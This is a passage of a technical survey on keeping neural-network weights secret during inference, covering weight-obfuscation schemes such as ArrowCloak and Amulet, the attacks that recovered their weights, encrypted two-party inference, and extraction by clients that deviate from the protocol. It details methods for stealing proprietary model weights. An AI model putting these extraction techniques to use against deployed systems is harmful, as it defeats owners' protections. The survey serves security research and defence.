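If every secret row points in nearly the same direction as its public counterpart, an attacker can undo a shuffle by matching each row to the public row closest to it in direction. This avoids trying every possible order, which no computer could do for a matrix with 768 rows because there are about $10^{1884}$ of them. A disguise therefore has to hide the rows' directions as well as their order.

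Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, measured how much their attack depends on having the public model that the disguised weights were fine-tuned from. They disguised a fine-tuned GPT-2 with ArrowCloak. With the public GPT-2 it came from, the attack put every row back in its place, and the recovered model scored 91% on SST-2. With another public model of the same shape, trained separately from scratch, the attack placed 0.09% of the rows correctly, and the recovered model scored 52%. The attacker could also tell in advance which public model was the right one, because its rows matched far more clearly.

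The attacks described below are therefore strongest against fine-tuned models. Training from scratch doesn't make a low-computation disguise secure, though, because the attacker may find other structure to use.

A public model can also undermine a disguise that mixes the rows. GroupCover (2024) combines weight vectors in groups, which hides their directions better than scaling does. Zhou and colleagues point out that it groups the vectors by the distances between them, which someone with the public model can estimate.

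### From partial shielding to ArrowCloak

The first designs to fail hid only part of the model, and the TEESlice study found in 2024 that they leaked private information through the unprotected layers. Hiding a few scattered weights has a similar weakness. NNSplitter changes about 0.002% of the weights and leaves the rest readable. According to Zheng and colleagues, the GroupCover paper found that even the changed weights are easy to locate, because trained weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size and the changed ones stand out as clusters.

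TEESlice leaves much less to disguise because the weights on the GPU are never trained on private data, but the owner has to build and train the model that way. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a rival design, reports tests in which three image classifiers rebuilt with TEESlice scored between 3.2 points below and 4.5 points above the originals.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang et al., USENIX Security 2025) next attacked the designs that disguised every weight, and proposed a new defence. Its attack, ArrowMatch, broke five lightweight schemes. All five shuffled and rescaled the rows of weights, which left each row's direction unchanged, so a disguised row still resembled its public counterpart. ArrowMatch used this resemblance to undo the shuffle, then used a small amount of labelled data to undo the rescaling.

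They responded with ArrowCloak, which adds to each row a multiple of $v$, a secret combination of the model's rows. This changes the row's direction, as it did when $(5,2)$ became $(18,12)$. Liu and colleagues report that the disguised rows were almost as dissimilar to the public ones as random vectors would be, and that ArrowMatch's performance fell to nearly the black-box level.

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights would mean solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that much modern cryptography relies on. The problem is to find the unknowns in many random linear equations modulo a number, when each equation's answer contains a small random error.

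Liu and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues' argument for basing ArrowCloak's security on the hardness of LWE does not work. Such an argument must show that any program that breaks the scheme could also be used to solve LWE. Wang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, rewriting ArrowCloak's equation to resemble LWE. The resemblance proves little, because LWE without the modular wrap-around looks almost the same and ordinary least squares can solve it under mild conditions. The rewriting also loses a scaling factor when it rounds the weights to whole numbers. LWE also needs random coefficients and independent errors, but ArrowCloak's coefficients and errors both come from the secret weights.

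A separate group, whose scheme MOSAIC appeared in July 2026, had also found a flaw in the LWE argument. Neither criticism by itself shows that ArrowCloak is insecure, since a scheme can be secure without a valid proof.

### How ArrowCloak failed

Liu and colleagues later broke this scheme, in August 2026, with an attack called ArrowRevelio. The attack works because every row's mask is a multiple of the same vector. An attacker can learn little from one row, but across hundreds of rows the shared vector is the strongest pattern in the matrix. In the layers they measured, the attack's estimate of the vector's direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees. Once an attacker removes that direction, the rows resemble their public counterparts again.

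The attack needed one disguised copy of the weights and the public parent model. It used no queries and no training data, and took 11.5 seconds for BERT-base on a workstation.

| Model and task | Original accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, images in 100 classes | 92.4% | 90.8% | 94.4% |
| BERT-base, sentiment | 91.6% | 91.9% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2, sentiment | 90.8% | 91.1% | 97.9% |

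The attack also recovered a medical image-segmentation model, whose outputs agreed 98% with the original's. It recovered two image generators less exactly. Sample pictures from one of them, an emoji generator, kept the main subject but differed in details such as accessories and backgrounds.

Wang and colleagues supported their LWE argument with tests showing that the changes made by fine-tuning look like random noise. Liu and colleagues repeated the tests on six models. All 73 protected layers of BERT passed, but none of the 128 layers in either image generator did. ArrowRevelio still restored every BERT row to its original position, so passing the tests gave no protection.

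A designer could use more than one shared vector. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base and estimated what it would cost the TEE:

| Shared vectors | Same answer as the original | TEE's extra work, as a share of running the layers itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than chance and the recovered model is useless. At that level, however, the correction takes as much arithmetic as running the layers inside the TEE, which is the same problem as with a dense mask. The figures are operation counts, not timings, and they describe only one attack. A better attack might recover more at each level.

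MOSAIC hands heavily masked weights to untrusted GPUs. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing system with a different guarantee, reports running MOSAIC's code on Nvidia H200 GPUs. The masked weights occupied about 290 GB and needed three untrusted GPUs, which took 479 milliseconds per generated token, compared with 22 milliseconds for Maverick's single untrusted GPU. This comparison comes from Maverick's own paper, and it includes the time needed to prepare MOSAIC's masks but not Maverick's.

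### Collapse and the limits of combining disguises

Breaking schemes one at a time invites designers to combine the pieces differently. Zhou and colleagues closed off that route in September 2026. They proved that any efficient combination of the four building blocks, in any order, can be rewritten as

$$\widetilde{W}=(W+S+L)\,D\,\Pi,$$

where $S$ is a sparse mask, $L$ a low-rank mask, $D$ a scaling and $\Pi$ a permutation. An attack on this single form therefore covers every scheme built from the four blocks.

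The Collapse attack works because none of the blocks hides the directions of the weight vectors. Scaling and shuffling do not change the directions, and a sparse mask changes too few entries to turn a vector noticeably. A low-rank mask disturbs only a few of the hundreds of dimensions in which each vector lies, leaving the others readable.

Collapse also exploits a common precaution. LoRO and ArrowCloak change their secret keys regularly so that no disguise stays in use for long. But each new copy hides some aspects of the weights and reveals others, so an attacker can compare several copies of the same matrix to recover what one copy hides. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing keys more often can make extraction easier. With a truly random dense mask, changing keys would be harmless because each new copy would reveal nothing.

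They tested five published schemes and the general form on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights, using at most 1% of the task's training data. Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, the surrogates scored as follows:

| Scheme | Surrogate trained directly from the disguised weights | Surrogate after Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| LoRO | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| ArrowCloak | 41.0% | 90.3% |
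| All four blocks together | 39.7% | 90.0% |

With undisguised weights, the attacker would have averaged 91.1%. In each of the 60 tests, the surrogate scored within three points of the undisguised weights for the same model and task. If the undisguised weights' score is close to the original's accuracy, the attacker wins the game every time at $\delta=0.05$. The results come from single runs, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

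Collapse needs several copies and some labelled data, while ArrowRevelio needs only one copy and no data. The main experiments kept the sparse mask fixed. Zhou and colleagues describe how the attack would work on a scheme that changes all four parts each time and say that it succeeds, but they report no measurements for that case.

### A new defence from the people who broke the old ones

Zhou and colleagues then proposed two more building blocks. One mixes pairs of weight vectors, so that no disguised vector points in the same direction as a single original. The other also mixes the inputs, which changes both the rows and the columns of the matrix. Their prototype ran a BERT block in 903 milliseconds, slightly faster than ArrowCloak.

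Against Collapse, the surrogates now averaged 62.2%, or 1.00 times the black-box baseline. Zhou and colleagues state that this is an empirical result for one attack and claim no formal guarantee. They did not adapt Collapse to the new mixing, and they leave adapted attacks to future work.

The average also makes the defence look stronger than it is. On two of the nine tests the surrogate scored 0.78 times the baseline, which Zhou and colleagues count in the defence's favour, but an attacker in that position would fall back on the black-box surrogate. If each score below the baseline counts as equal to it, the average rises to about 1.06. On one task the disguised weights still raised the attacker's accuracy from 51% to 67%, though part of that gain may come from the weak baseline there. Like this defence now, ArrowCloak in 2025 had stopped the attack it was built to stop, and nobody had yet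 published an attack on ArrowCloak itself.

### Amulet's claim of a proof

Amulet, which Mao and colleagues presented in December 2025, aims for a real proof. It uses dense masks and avoids the cost of removing them by leaving them in place until the end. The TEE draws secret invertible matrices $Q_0, Q_1, Q_2$ and so on, and releases

$$\widetilde{W}_i=Q_{i-1}^{-1}\,W_i\,Q_i.$$

Suppose each matrix is a single number, with $W_1=5$, $Q_0=2$ and $Q_1=4$. The GPU gets $\widetilde{W}_1=5\cdot4/2=10$. For the input 3, it receives the disguised value $3\cdot2=6$ and computes $6\cdot10=60$, which is the right answer, 15, times the next mask, 4. Each layer cancels the previous mask and applies the next, so the TEE only has to disguise the input and unmask the final output. The non-linear functions also run on the GPU, after a step that replaces the mask with random factors and shuffling.

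With only two TEE interactions per inference, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as the unprotected model on a laptop GPU, and was eight to nine times as fast as running everything inside the TEE. These times exclude preparing the fresh random material that every inference needs, which took the TEE about 0.7 seconds for BERT-base or the smallest GPT-2. The device can do this while idle, but a user who sends many requests in a row will have to wait. Amulet also roughly tripled the storage needed for the larger image classifiers.

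Mao and colleagues state their main result as

$$I(W;\,\mathcal{O}_1,\dots,\mathcal{O}_t)=0.$$

Here $\mathcal{O}_i$ is what the GPU sees of a layer in the $i$-th inference, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A value of zero means perfect secrecy for any polynomial number $t$ of inferences, even when the user chooses the inputs.

The theorems assume that the masks are secret, independent and uniformly random among all invertible matrices. No such distribution exists over the real numbers, just as there is no way to pick a number uniformly from an infinite line. Amulet instead draws the entries between −1 and 1, which leaks information about the weights. Suppose a layer has one weight, which is either 10 or 0.1. The GPU receives that weight multiplied by one random number and divided by another. The result is larger than 1 in size 95%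 of the time if the weight is 10, and 5% of the time if it is 0.1, so someone who sees the result can guess the weight correctly 95% of the time.

The proof doesn't account for this because it shows only that, for any candidate weights and any released matrix, some masks would turn those weights into that matrix. Every candidate therefore remains possible, but perfect secrecy also requires that seeing the matrix doesn't change how likely each candidate is. The one-weight example shows that a real layer reveals something, but not how much.

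Repeated use is also a concern, because Amulet draws a fresh mask for each input but reuses the matrices $Q_i$ across inferences. The theorems cover this reuse only for a single layer whose masks are independent. In the full model, neighbouring layers share a mask, and the connections that skip over an attention block force its input and output to have the same mask. Mao and colleagues extend the result to the whole model by citing a general composition theorem, but that step needs its own argument because the layers share secrets.

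The GPU also gets some information about the activations. ReLU gives the right result on disguised numbers only if the random factors are positive, so the GPU can compute the share of a layer's activations that are positive. In attention, the GPU applies softmax to the real scores, disguised only by reordering the tokens, and none of the three theorems covers that step. The theorem for linear layers relies on the activations being completely hidden from the GPU.

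Mao and colleagues also show that the obfuscated weights have a very different distribution from the originals. But ArrowCloak's disguised rows looked unrelated to the originals too, until someone examined them together.

None of this is an attack. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested Amulet, and the weaknesses they identified in other disguises don't carry over directly. Amulet's masks mix all the rows and columns, so no weight vector keeps its direction, and they have no small shared pattern to remove. But without a repaired proof, Amulet's security can be judged only by the attacks people have tried, as with the disguises that need less computation.

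## Checking a proof that rests on hard problems: encryption and secret sharing

When the owner keeps the model on a server, the user's device (the client) never receives the weights, so the owner does not need to disguise them. But the client receives messages computed from the weights at every layer of every query. The proofs that these messages are harmless assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and most also assume that the client follows the protocol.

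### From Gazelle to the systems of 2026

In 2018, Gazelle set the pattern of using homomorphic encryption for the multiplications and garbled circuits for ReLU. A garbled circuit is a scrambled logic circuit that one party prepares and the other evaluates without seeing the values inside. In 2020, Delphi moved the encrypted work into a preparation phase, before the client has an input. In 2022, Cheetah packed the numbers into each ciphertext (encrypted message) so that the server could avoid rotation, a slow operation.

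Cheetah's packing avoids rotations, but most of each returned ciphertext carries no useful data. For one layer of the image classifier ResNet-18, Yu and colleagues count 2,288 rotations with Gazelle's method and none with Cheetah's, but Cheetah's server has to send back 256 ciphertexts. Their own system, OptiPrime, uses 10 rotations and sends back 8 ciphertexts.

Language models are harder to run under encryption. EncFormer (Zhu and colleagues) runs BERT-base on 128 tokens in 2.1 minutes over a fast local network and 8.9 minutes over a slow one. Both times combine measured computation with calculated network delay. The same model without protection takes 4.5 milliseconds on one GPU, so encryption makes it roughly 30,000 times slower over the fast network.

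*SecMoE* deals with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to one of several sub-networks. A server that loaded only the chosen sub-network's weights would learn something about the token, so *SecMoE* makes the choice under encryption. It took 15.2 times as long to run a model 63 times larger.

### One encrypted layer, step by step

We reuse the layer from the SLIP example. Its weights have the rows $(5,2)$ and $(3,6)$, the activation is $(3,2)$, the correct output is $(19,21)$, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The client and the server start with random-looking shares of the activation.

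| Step | Party | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with shares | Both | | Client (60, 71), server (44, 32) |
| Encrypt and send | Client | | Encryption of (60, 71) |
| Add the other share | Server | $(60,71)+(44,32)$ | Encryption of (3, 2) |
| Multiply by the weights | Server | $W(3,2)$ | Encryption of (19, 21) |
| Subtract a random mask | Server | $(19,21)-(88,35)$ | Encryption of (32, 87) |
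| Decrypt | Client | | (32, 87) |
| Compute ReLU jointly | Both | $\text{ReLU}\big((32,87)+(88,35)\big)$ | Client (70, 9), server (50, 12) |

The new shares add up to $(19,21)$ modulo 101, and the next layer starts from these shares. The server never sees the activation, because it works on ciphertexts it cannot decrypt. The client sees $(60,71)$, $(32,87)$ and $(70,9)$, which all look random to it, and learns the model's answer after the last layer.

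The encrypted part can happen in advance. Yang and colleagues use the identity

$$XW=UW+(X-U)W,$$

where $X$ is the activation and $U$ a random matrix that the client draws before it has any input. During preparation the client sends an encryption of $U$ and gets back $UW-R$, with $R$ the server's mask. When the real input arrives, the client only has to send its share of $X$ minus $U$, and the server does the rest on ordinary numbers. This makes the user's wait shorter but leaves the strength of the guarantee as it was. The online message looks perfectly masked, yet the server also holds an encryption of the mask, so the client's data is only as safe as the encryption.

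### Learning with errors

That encryption relies on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations whose answers are slightly wrong. Take two unknowns modulo 101:

$$23s_1+58s_2=49,\qquad 71s_1+15s_2=71.$$

Schoolbook elimination gives $s_1=7$ and $s_2=12$. If someone adds small errors to the right-hand sides, so that they become 50 and 69, elimination gives 23 and 91, which are far from the correct values. The method multiplies the equations by large numbers, which also multiplies the errors until they make the answer wrong.

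An attacker can try all 10,201 pairs when there are two unknowns, but nobody knows a feasible method for thousands of unknowns, even with as many equations as the attacker wants.

To build encryption from this, the client uses the unknowns as its secret key. It multiplies its message by a large number, so that the error doesn't obscure it, and adds the result to the right-hand side of a fresh random equation. To anyone without the key, the sum looks like a random number. To decrypt it, the client uses the key to compute the left-hand side, subtracts that, and rounds the error away.

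Fully random equations would be impractical, because a batch of 8,192 equations in 8,192 unknowns needs about 67 million random coefficients. Real systems therefore use ring-LWE, where a single random list of 8,192 numbers yields all 8,192 equations by shifting the list and flipping the sign of any number that wraps past the end. This structure makes encrypted inference fast enough to consider, but it also gives attackers something to exploit.

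### Choosing parameters for 128-bit security

A claim of 128-bit security means that the best known attack would take about $2^{128}$ operations. Designers choose the number of unknowns $N$, the ciphertext modulus $q$, and the size of the error. More unknowns make the problem harder, while a larger modulus with the same error makes it easier because the error is smaller relative to the modulus.

The error grows with each encrypted multiplication, and decryption fails once it reaches the message, so the modulus must be large enough to leave room for that growth. OptiPrime does one multiplication before the client decrypts, so a modulus of about 64 bits is enough, plus 32 bits for an auxiliary number used in rotations. Yu and colleagues combine this with $N=8{,}192$. At that size, the limit in published tables for 128-bit security is a little over 200 bits, well above the total of about 96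 bits.

EncFormer does up to ten multiplications in a row, and each uses up about 42 bits. It needs more than 420 bits in all, so Zhu and colleagues use $N=32{,}768$ or more.

Such tables come from estimates of how much computation known attacks need. Theorems link random LWE instances to the hardest cases of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). These theorems are good reason to trust the general design, but they do not yield a figure of 128 bits for the sizes people use. When a paper states a security level, a reader can check $N$, $q$ and the error against a current table. Using a current table matters for reasons that became clear in the autumn of 2026.

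### What hides the weights from a client that holds the key

Encryption cannot hide the weights from the client, because the client can decrypt everything it receives. Other parts of the protocol must hide them.

The server's mask is a one-time mask over the whole range of messages, so it hides the layer's output perfectly.

However, the mask does not hide the error. Suppose the modulus is 1,000 and messages are single digits, which encryption multiplies by 100. The client encrypts the message 3 with an error of 2, so decryption without rounding would give 302. The server multiplies the ciphertext by its weight, 3, which changes this value to 906. It then subtracts a mask of 5, scaled to 500, which leaves 406. The message is now 4, and the client learns nothing from it. But the error has grown from 2 to 6, and the client, which chose the original error, can divide 6 by 2 to find that the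 weight is 3.

The usual remedy is for the server to add a much larger random error. A weight of 3 would leave an error of 6 and a weight of 1 an error of 2, so if the server draws its error from 80 consecutive values, the two resulting distributions differ by 4/80, or 5%. This is statistical secrecy, and to reduce the difference to the customary $2^{-40}$, the server's error has to be about a trillion times the error it covers.

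A ciphertext also has a second part, made from the random coefficients of the equations. The server's multiplication changes this part in a way that depends on the weights too, and the client knows its original value. To hide the weights, the server adds a fresh encryption of zero, which changes the ciphertext without changing the message. A fresh encryption looks random only if LWE is hard, so this protection is computational. A scheme has circuit privacy if the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation except its result.

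The last step is the non-linear one. Computing ReLU requires knowing whether the hidden number is positive, which neither party can tell from its own share. Most systems do this with oblivious transfer, in which one party offers two messages and the other receives the one it chooses, without the sender learning which. Yu and colleagues use a fast version that relies on a relative of LWE that works with bits, and they set its security parameter to 128. If this step leaked the server's share, the client could add it to its own to get the true activation at every layer, then recover the weights by solving the linear equations that defeat SLIP's plain split.

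| Component | What it hides | From whom | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of the client's share | The client's data | Server | Computational |
| The server's uniform mask | The layer's output | Client | Perfect |
| The server's added error | The weights' trace in the ciphertext's error | Client | Statistical |
| Fresh encryption of zero | The weights' trace in the rest of the ciphertext | Client | Computational |
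| Two-party non-linear step | Each party's share | The other party | Computational |

Overall, the weights have computational protection. Yang and colleagues prove that no amount of computing power would reveal the weights from the values that the client decrypts. The ciphertexts that carry those values need a separate argument.

Papers often leave this argument out. Yu and colleagues base OptiPrime's security on the encryption, the fact that the weights never leave the server, and the guarantees of the frameworks it extends. Their threat model does not mention the error. With a 64-bit modulus and 21-bit messages, the error has to stay below about $2^{42}$ for decryption to work. Adding enough error to hide the original at the $2^{-40}$ level would keep the total within that limit only if the original error were no larger than 4, and a fresh encryption's error is often larger than that, even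 before it is multiplied by any weight. More efficient ways of hiding the error exist, and the implementation may use one, but a reader who wants to rely on the system for weight secrecy should check which method it uses.

EncFormer handles the error more neatly. Its encryption combines message and error into a single number, and its mask is uniform over the entire ciphertext modulus, so one mask covers both. Zhu and colleagues' security argument for this step again concerns the value that the client decrypts. In the protocol as written, the mask changes only the first part of the ciphertext, and the argument does not address the second.

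### From the parts to a theorem

Zhu and colleagues prove that if the encryption is secure, and the two-party steps and the conversions between encryption and shares are secure against honest-but-curious parties, then so is EncFormer's full inference.

The proof is a standard one called a hybrid argument. Each of the protocol's $K$ components has its own simulator. Start with the real messages and replace those of the first component with simulated ones. No efficient test notices, because that component is secure. Then replace the second component's messages, and so on until everything is fake. A test that could tell the first version from the last would have to notice at least one of the replacements, so

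$$\text{advantage on the whole}\ \le\ \sum_{j=1}^{K}\text{advantage on component } j.$$

The argument is sound, but its guarantee depends on the security of each part. If one conversion lacks circuit privacy, the theorem's premise is false, so the theorem does not establish that the weights are secure.

The theorem also specifies what the client may know, which in the threat model is the architecture. But EncFormer's protocol for normalisation, which rescales activations, takes the learned scale and shift of each normalisation layer as public inputs. In BERT-base these are about 37,000 of some 110 million parameters. The constants that replace softmax are also public, and Zhu and colleagues obtain them by training. Few owners would mind revealing these values, but they are learned parameters, so a claim to hide "the weights" should list them as exceptions.

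### If an assumption falls

The harm depends on which assumption fails, and on who recorded the messages.

If someone found a fast way to solve ring-LWE, a server that had kept its old traffic could decrypt the clients' shares, add its own shares, and read what users had typed years earlier, and the clients could do nothing about it. An outsider who had recorded the same traffic would learn the clients' shares and the masked outputs, but these would be useless without the server's shares.

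The threat to the weights comes from the clients. A client that had kept records of its sessions could later strip the fresh encryptions of zero from the ciphertexts. If the assumption behind oblivious transfer failed, the client might also recover the server's shares from the recorded non-linear steps.

No later discovery helps against a truly random one-time mask, and this is the real advantage of SLIP's messages over encrypted ones. (It does not extend to SLIP's exposed weights.)

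### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-held belief that the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Cryptographers choose LWE parameters by estimating the resources that known attacks need, not by relying on this hypothesis. But *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), mentions in a footnote recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's result and run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The statement gives no figures for the sizes in use.

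The statement's main subject is a separate set of results from Anthropic, which concern quantum computers. For structured lattices of the kind behind ring-LWE, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm whose running time is about

$$n^{O(\log n)},$$

where $n$ is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and none on either kind that runs on ordinary computers.

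The new algorithm is impractical against the parameter sizes used to protect internet traffic. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations to break even the smallest parameters of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the lattice standards of the US standards agency NIST. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, advises users of those standards to do nothing for now.

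The attack is a greater concern for hybrid inference than for the standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep $n$ at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks, and CIRG points out that the speed-up appears only as $n$ grows. Homomorphic encryption instead uses a single block with a large $n$, which is 8,192 in OptiPrime and 32,768 or 65,536 in EncFormer. If the running time follows the formula, doubling $n$ from 8,192 to 16,384 raises the exponent by only about 16%, whereas the exponent would roughly double under earlier attacks. Ryan describes the sizes at which the attack outperforms earlier ones as extremely large, so these systems may well be safe too, but CIRG's estimates do not cover them.

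CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. It recommends the highest security level practical for each application, and designs that let an operator quickly replace one scheme with another. A higher security level would slow encrypted inference, because doubling $n$ doubles the size of a ciphertext, and Yu and colleagues found that sending ciphertexts was already the main bottleneck. Unstructured lattices would slow it far more, because they add millions of coefficients.

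In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, but wrote that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, both NIST standards, are lattice schemes, so the weaknesses apparently do not affect the lattice problems they rely on. There is also no sign that the weaknesses affect ring-LWE as used in homomorphic encryption.

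An inference system contains other cryptography, though. Many implementations set up their oblivious transfers with a few exchanges based on elliptic curves, an older kind of public-key cryptography. As long as the affected algorithms are secret, an operator cannot rule out a weakness in these exchanges. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move to post-quantum cryptography forward to the first half of 2027, and anyone who runs encrypted inference also has a reason to check the setup phase for older algorithms.

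### A client that cheats

All of this assumes that the client uses the shares it was given. In the worked layer, the client holds 32 and the server 88 for a hidden activation of 19. If the client uses 42 instead, the hidden activation becomes 29. The server cannot detect the change, because the randomness that hides the activation also makes 42 as plausible a share as 32.

The honest-but-curious proof does not apply here, because its simulator reproduces only what a client sees when it follows the protocol. A dishonest client can change the network's inner values and so send the server queries that no ordinary user could send.

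*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to turn this into an attack. The attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack of the time and worked on much deeper networks, but it required the model to return its raw scores.

SEEK removed that condition and worked from labels alone. At the 45.8 queries per weight that Chen and Fan measured, extracting all 11.7 million parameters of ResNet-18 would take about 536 million queries. The label-only black-box attack of Ito and colleagues used 106 billion queries on a network with 96 hidden neurons.

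The result is also more exact than black-box access allows, since queries alone reveal weights only up to rescaling and reordering. A client with access to the intermediate layers recovers the exact stored values, except for some constants in the last layer that do not affect the label.

Encrypted inference is slow, which helps the owner. OptiPrime takes 2.9 seconds for a ResNet-18 query, so 536 million queries in sequence would take about 49 years. But each layer can be attacked independently, and Chen and Fan note that an attacker could easily spread the work over many machines. Limiting queries per account helps as long as the attacker cannot open many accounts.

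OptiPrime, EncFormer, SecMoE and the algorithms of Yang and colleagues all still assume, five years after Muse, that the client follows the protocol. Si Chen and Junfeng Fan, who wrote SEEK, are among OptiPrime's authors, so the assumption is unlikely to be an oversight. Researchers who study speed compare their systems with earlier ones under the same assumption, but a model owner who sells access to strangers cannot rely on it.

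### Shares with tags

Authenticating the shares defends against these attacks. The server picks a secret number $\alpha$, and the two parties hold shares of every hidden value $x$ and of its tag, $\alpha x$. If $\alpha=9$ and $x=19$, the tag is 171, or 70 modulo 101. If the client shifts $x$ by 10, the correct tag shifts by 90. The client does not know $\alpha$, so it has to guess the tag's shift, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. Like SLIP's integrity check, this check holds against a client with unlimited computing power and fails only with a small probability that depends on the modulus.

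The fastest protocols use a power of two as the modulus, which makes comparisons efficient, but tags work badly with such a modulus. In OptiPrime, which works modulo $2^{21}$, a client that shifts a value by $2^{20}$ has to shift the tag by $2^{20}\alpha$, which is 0 if $\alpha$ is even and $2^{20}$ if $\alpha$ is odd. The client can therefore pass the check half the time by guessing. Designers can compute the tags with a larger modulus, which requires more data, or use a prime, which slows down the non-linear step.

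Lehmkuhl and colleagues built their own protected system, also called MUSE, by adding tags to Delphi. They also needed a mechanism for the step where the client's shares enter a garbled circuit. It releases the client's circuit inputs only if they match the tagged values.

| Phase | Time compared with the unprotected protocol | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 2.2 times | About 20 times |
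| While the user waits | 1.7 to 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

The preparation figures are for a small image classifier and come from Lehmkuhl and colleagues' conference slides. The main obstacle is the twentyfold traffic. MUSE was 13 to 21 times faster than general-purpose protocols that resist cheating.

In *SIMC*, Chandran, Gupta and colleagues claim security against malicious clients "at semi-honest cost". Their protocol produces the tags within the non-linear step, so each layer passes tagged shares to the next. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) improved on it. In the same year, Chen and Fan still described the computation and communication required by this line of work as significant.

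All of these protocols guard against a cheating client but assume an honest-but-curious server. That suits an owner who wants to protect the weights, but the client has no assurance that the server computes the right answer, or that a server deviating from the protocol cannot learn the client's input.

The other defense, which Chen and Fan suggest, is to run inference entirely under homomorphic encryption, so that the client has no intermediate shares to alter. The client sends one encrypted input and receives one encrypted answer. The server then has to refresh the ciphertexts periodically to reduce their error, which is slow. Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same encryption library on BERT-base, and over a fast network their hybrid was 1.9 and 3.5 times faster than two fully encrypted systems. Closing off the attack would therefore slow inference by roughly those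 factors, which is less than one might expect. The final ciphertext still needs circuit privacy, and the server still has to guard against malformed ciphertexts.

Finally, the protocols assume that the owner of the weights runs the server, but many providers rent their machines. Sperling and Kulkarni's *SONNI* describes a way to steal a model undetectably when a third party does the encrypted computation, even if the parties encrypt under several different keys.

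## Checking the randomness

SLIP, encrypted inference and most schemes that obfuscate weights depend on random numbers that the trusted side generates. The masking proofs assume that each mask is uniform, unknown to the untrusted party, independent of everything that party has already seen, and used only once. A device can violate any of these assumptions and still give correct answers, because the mask cancels out whether or not it is secure, so ordinary testing won't reveal the problem.

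### What a fresh mask costs

A processor core with built-in encryption instructions can produce several gigabytes of cryptographic-quality random numbers per second. The masks for one matrix per layer of LLaMA-3 8B total 1.8 megabytes per token, so generating them takes about a millisecond. Most of the computation goes into the cancellation term, which takes as many multiplications as the layer that the trusted party wanted to offload.

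Refael and colleagues acknowledge that preparing these terms in advance, as SLIP does, takes a lot of computation and requires Charlie to keep the exposed matrices as well as the secret ones. On a small enclave, preparing the terms for a 1,000-token answer would take 37 minutes at the 70 milliseconds per layer that Saini and colleagues measured. The terms for just one matrix per layer would fill 524 megabytes, four times the protected memory of a first-generation SGX enclave.

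As a remedy, Saini and colleagues suggest that the model's owner could prepare the terms on a server and send them to the device, but they point out that the device would then depend on its network connection. The server would also be doing the multiplications that the owner wanted to offload, though it would do them earlier.

A shortcut that saves memory and time is to store a few masks with their cancellation terms and mix them. For each new input, the trusted execution environment (TEE) multiplies each stored mask by a random coefficient and adds the results. Matrix multiplication is linear, so combining the stored cancellation terms with the same coefficients cancels the new mask. With ten stored masks on LLaMA-3 8B, the memory needed per layer falls from about 224 MB to 0.7 MB, and the time falls from 70 milliseconds to 0.23 milliseconds.

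Saini and colleagues timed fresh and mixed masks on real SGX hardware. For a prompt of 128 tokens, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.61 seconds with mixed ones. With eight prompts at once, throughput was 0.5 tokens per second with fresh masks and 18.6 with mixed ones. The enclave code ran on a single thread, so a better implementation would be faster, but a three-minute wait for the first token is too long for a chatbot.

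### What ten stored masks can hide

The shortcut fails because it produces too few masks. For example, there are $7^3=343$ possible masks for vectors of three numbers modulo 7, but mixing two stored masks with two random coefficients produces at most 49. If David knew the two stored masks, each message would let him rule out at least six-sevenths of the possible activations.

In LLaMA-3 8B, a mask has 14,336 entries modulo the prime $2^{31}-1$, and each entry needs about 31 random bits. A uniform mask therefore needs about 444,000 random bits, but ten coefficients supply only about 310.

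Using few random numbers doesn't by itself make the masks useless, since a pseudorandom generator also starts from few random bits. But no efficient algorithm can find a relation among a good generator's outputs. Here, every mixed mask is a linear combination of the same ten vectors, a relation that linear algebra easily finds. Ten random numbers can hide at most ten dimensions of a 14,336-dimensional activation. The same directions are also exposed in every message, so the attacker can combine what different messages reveal.

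Saini and colleagues used this to recover a layer's secret reordering of the weights, which was the only thing that disguised them. The attack's running time for one layer was:

| Model | Entries per mask | Random bits needed | Random bits from ten coefficients | Time for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 444,000 | 310 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 667,000 | 310 | 14.3 minutes |
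| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 889,000 | 310 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 1,651,000 | 310 | 100.7 minutes |

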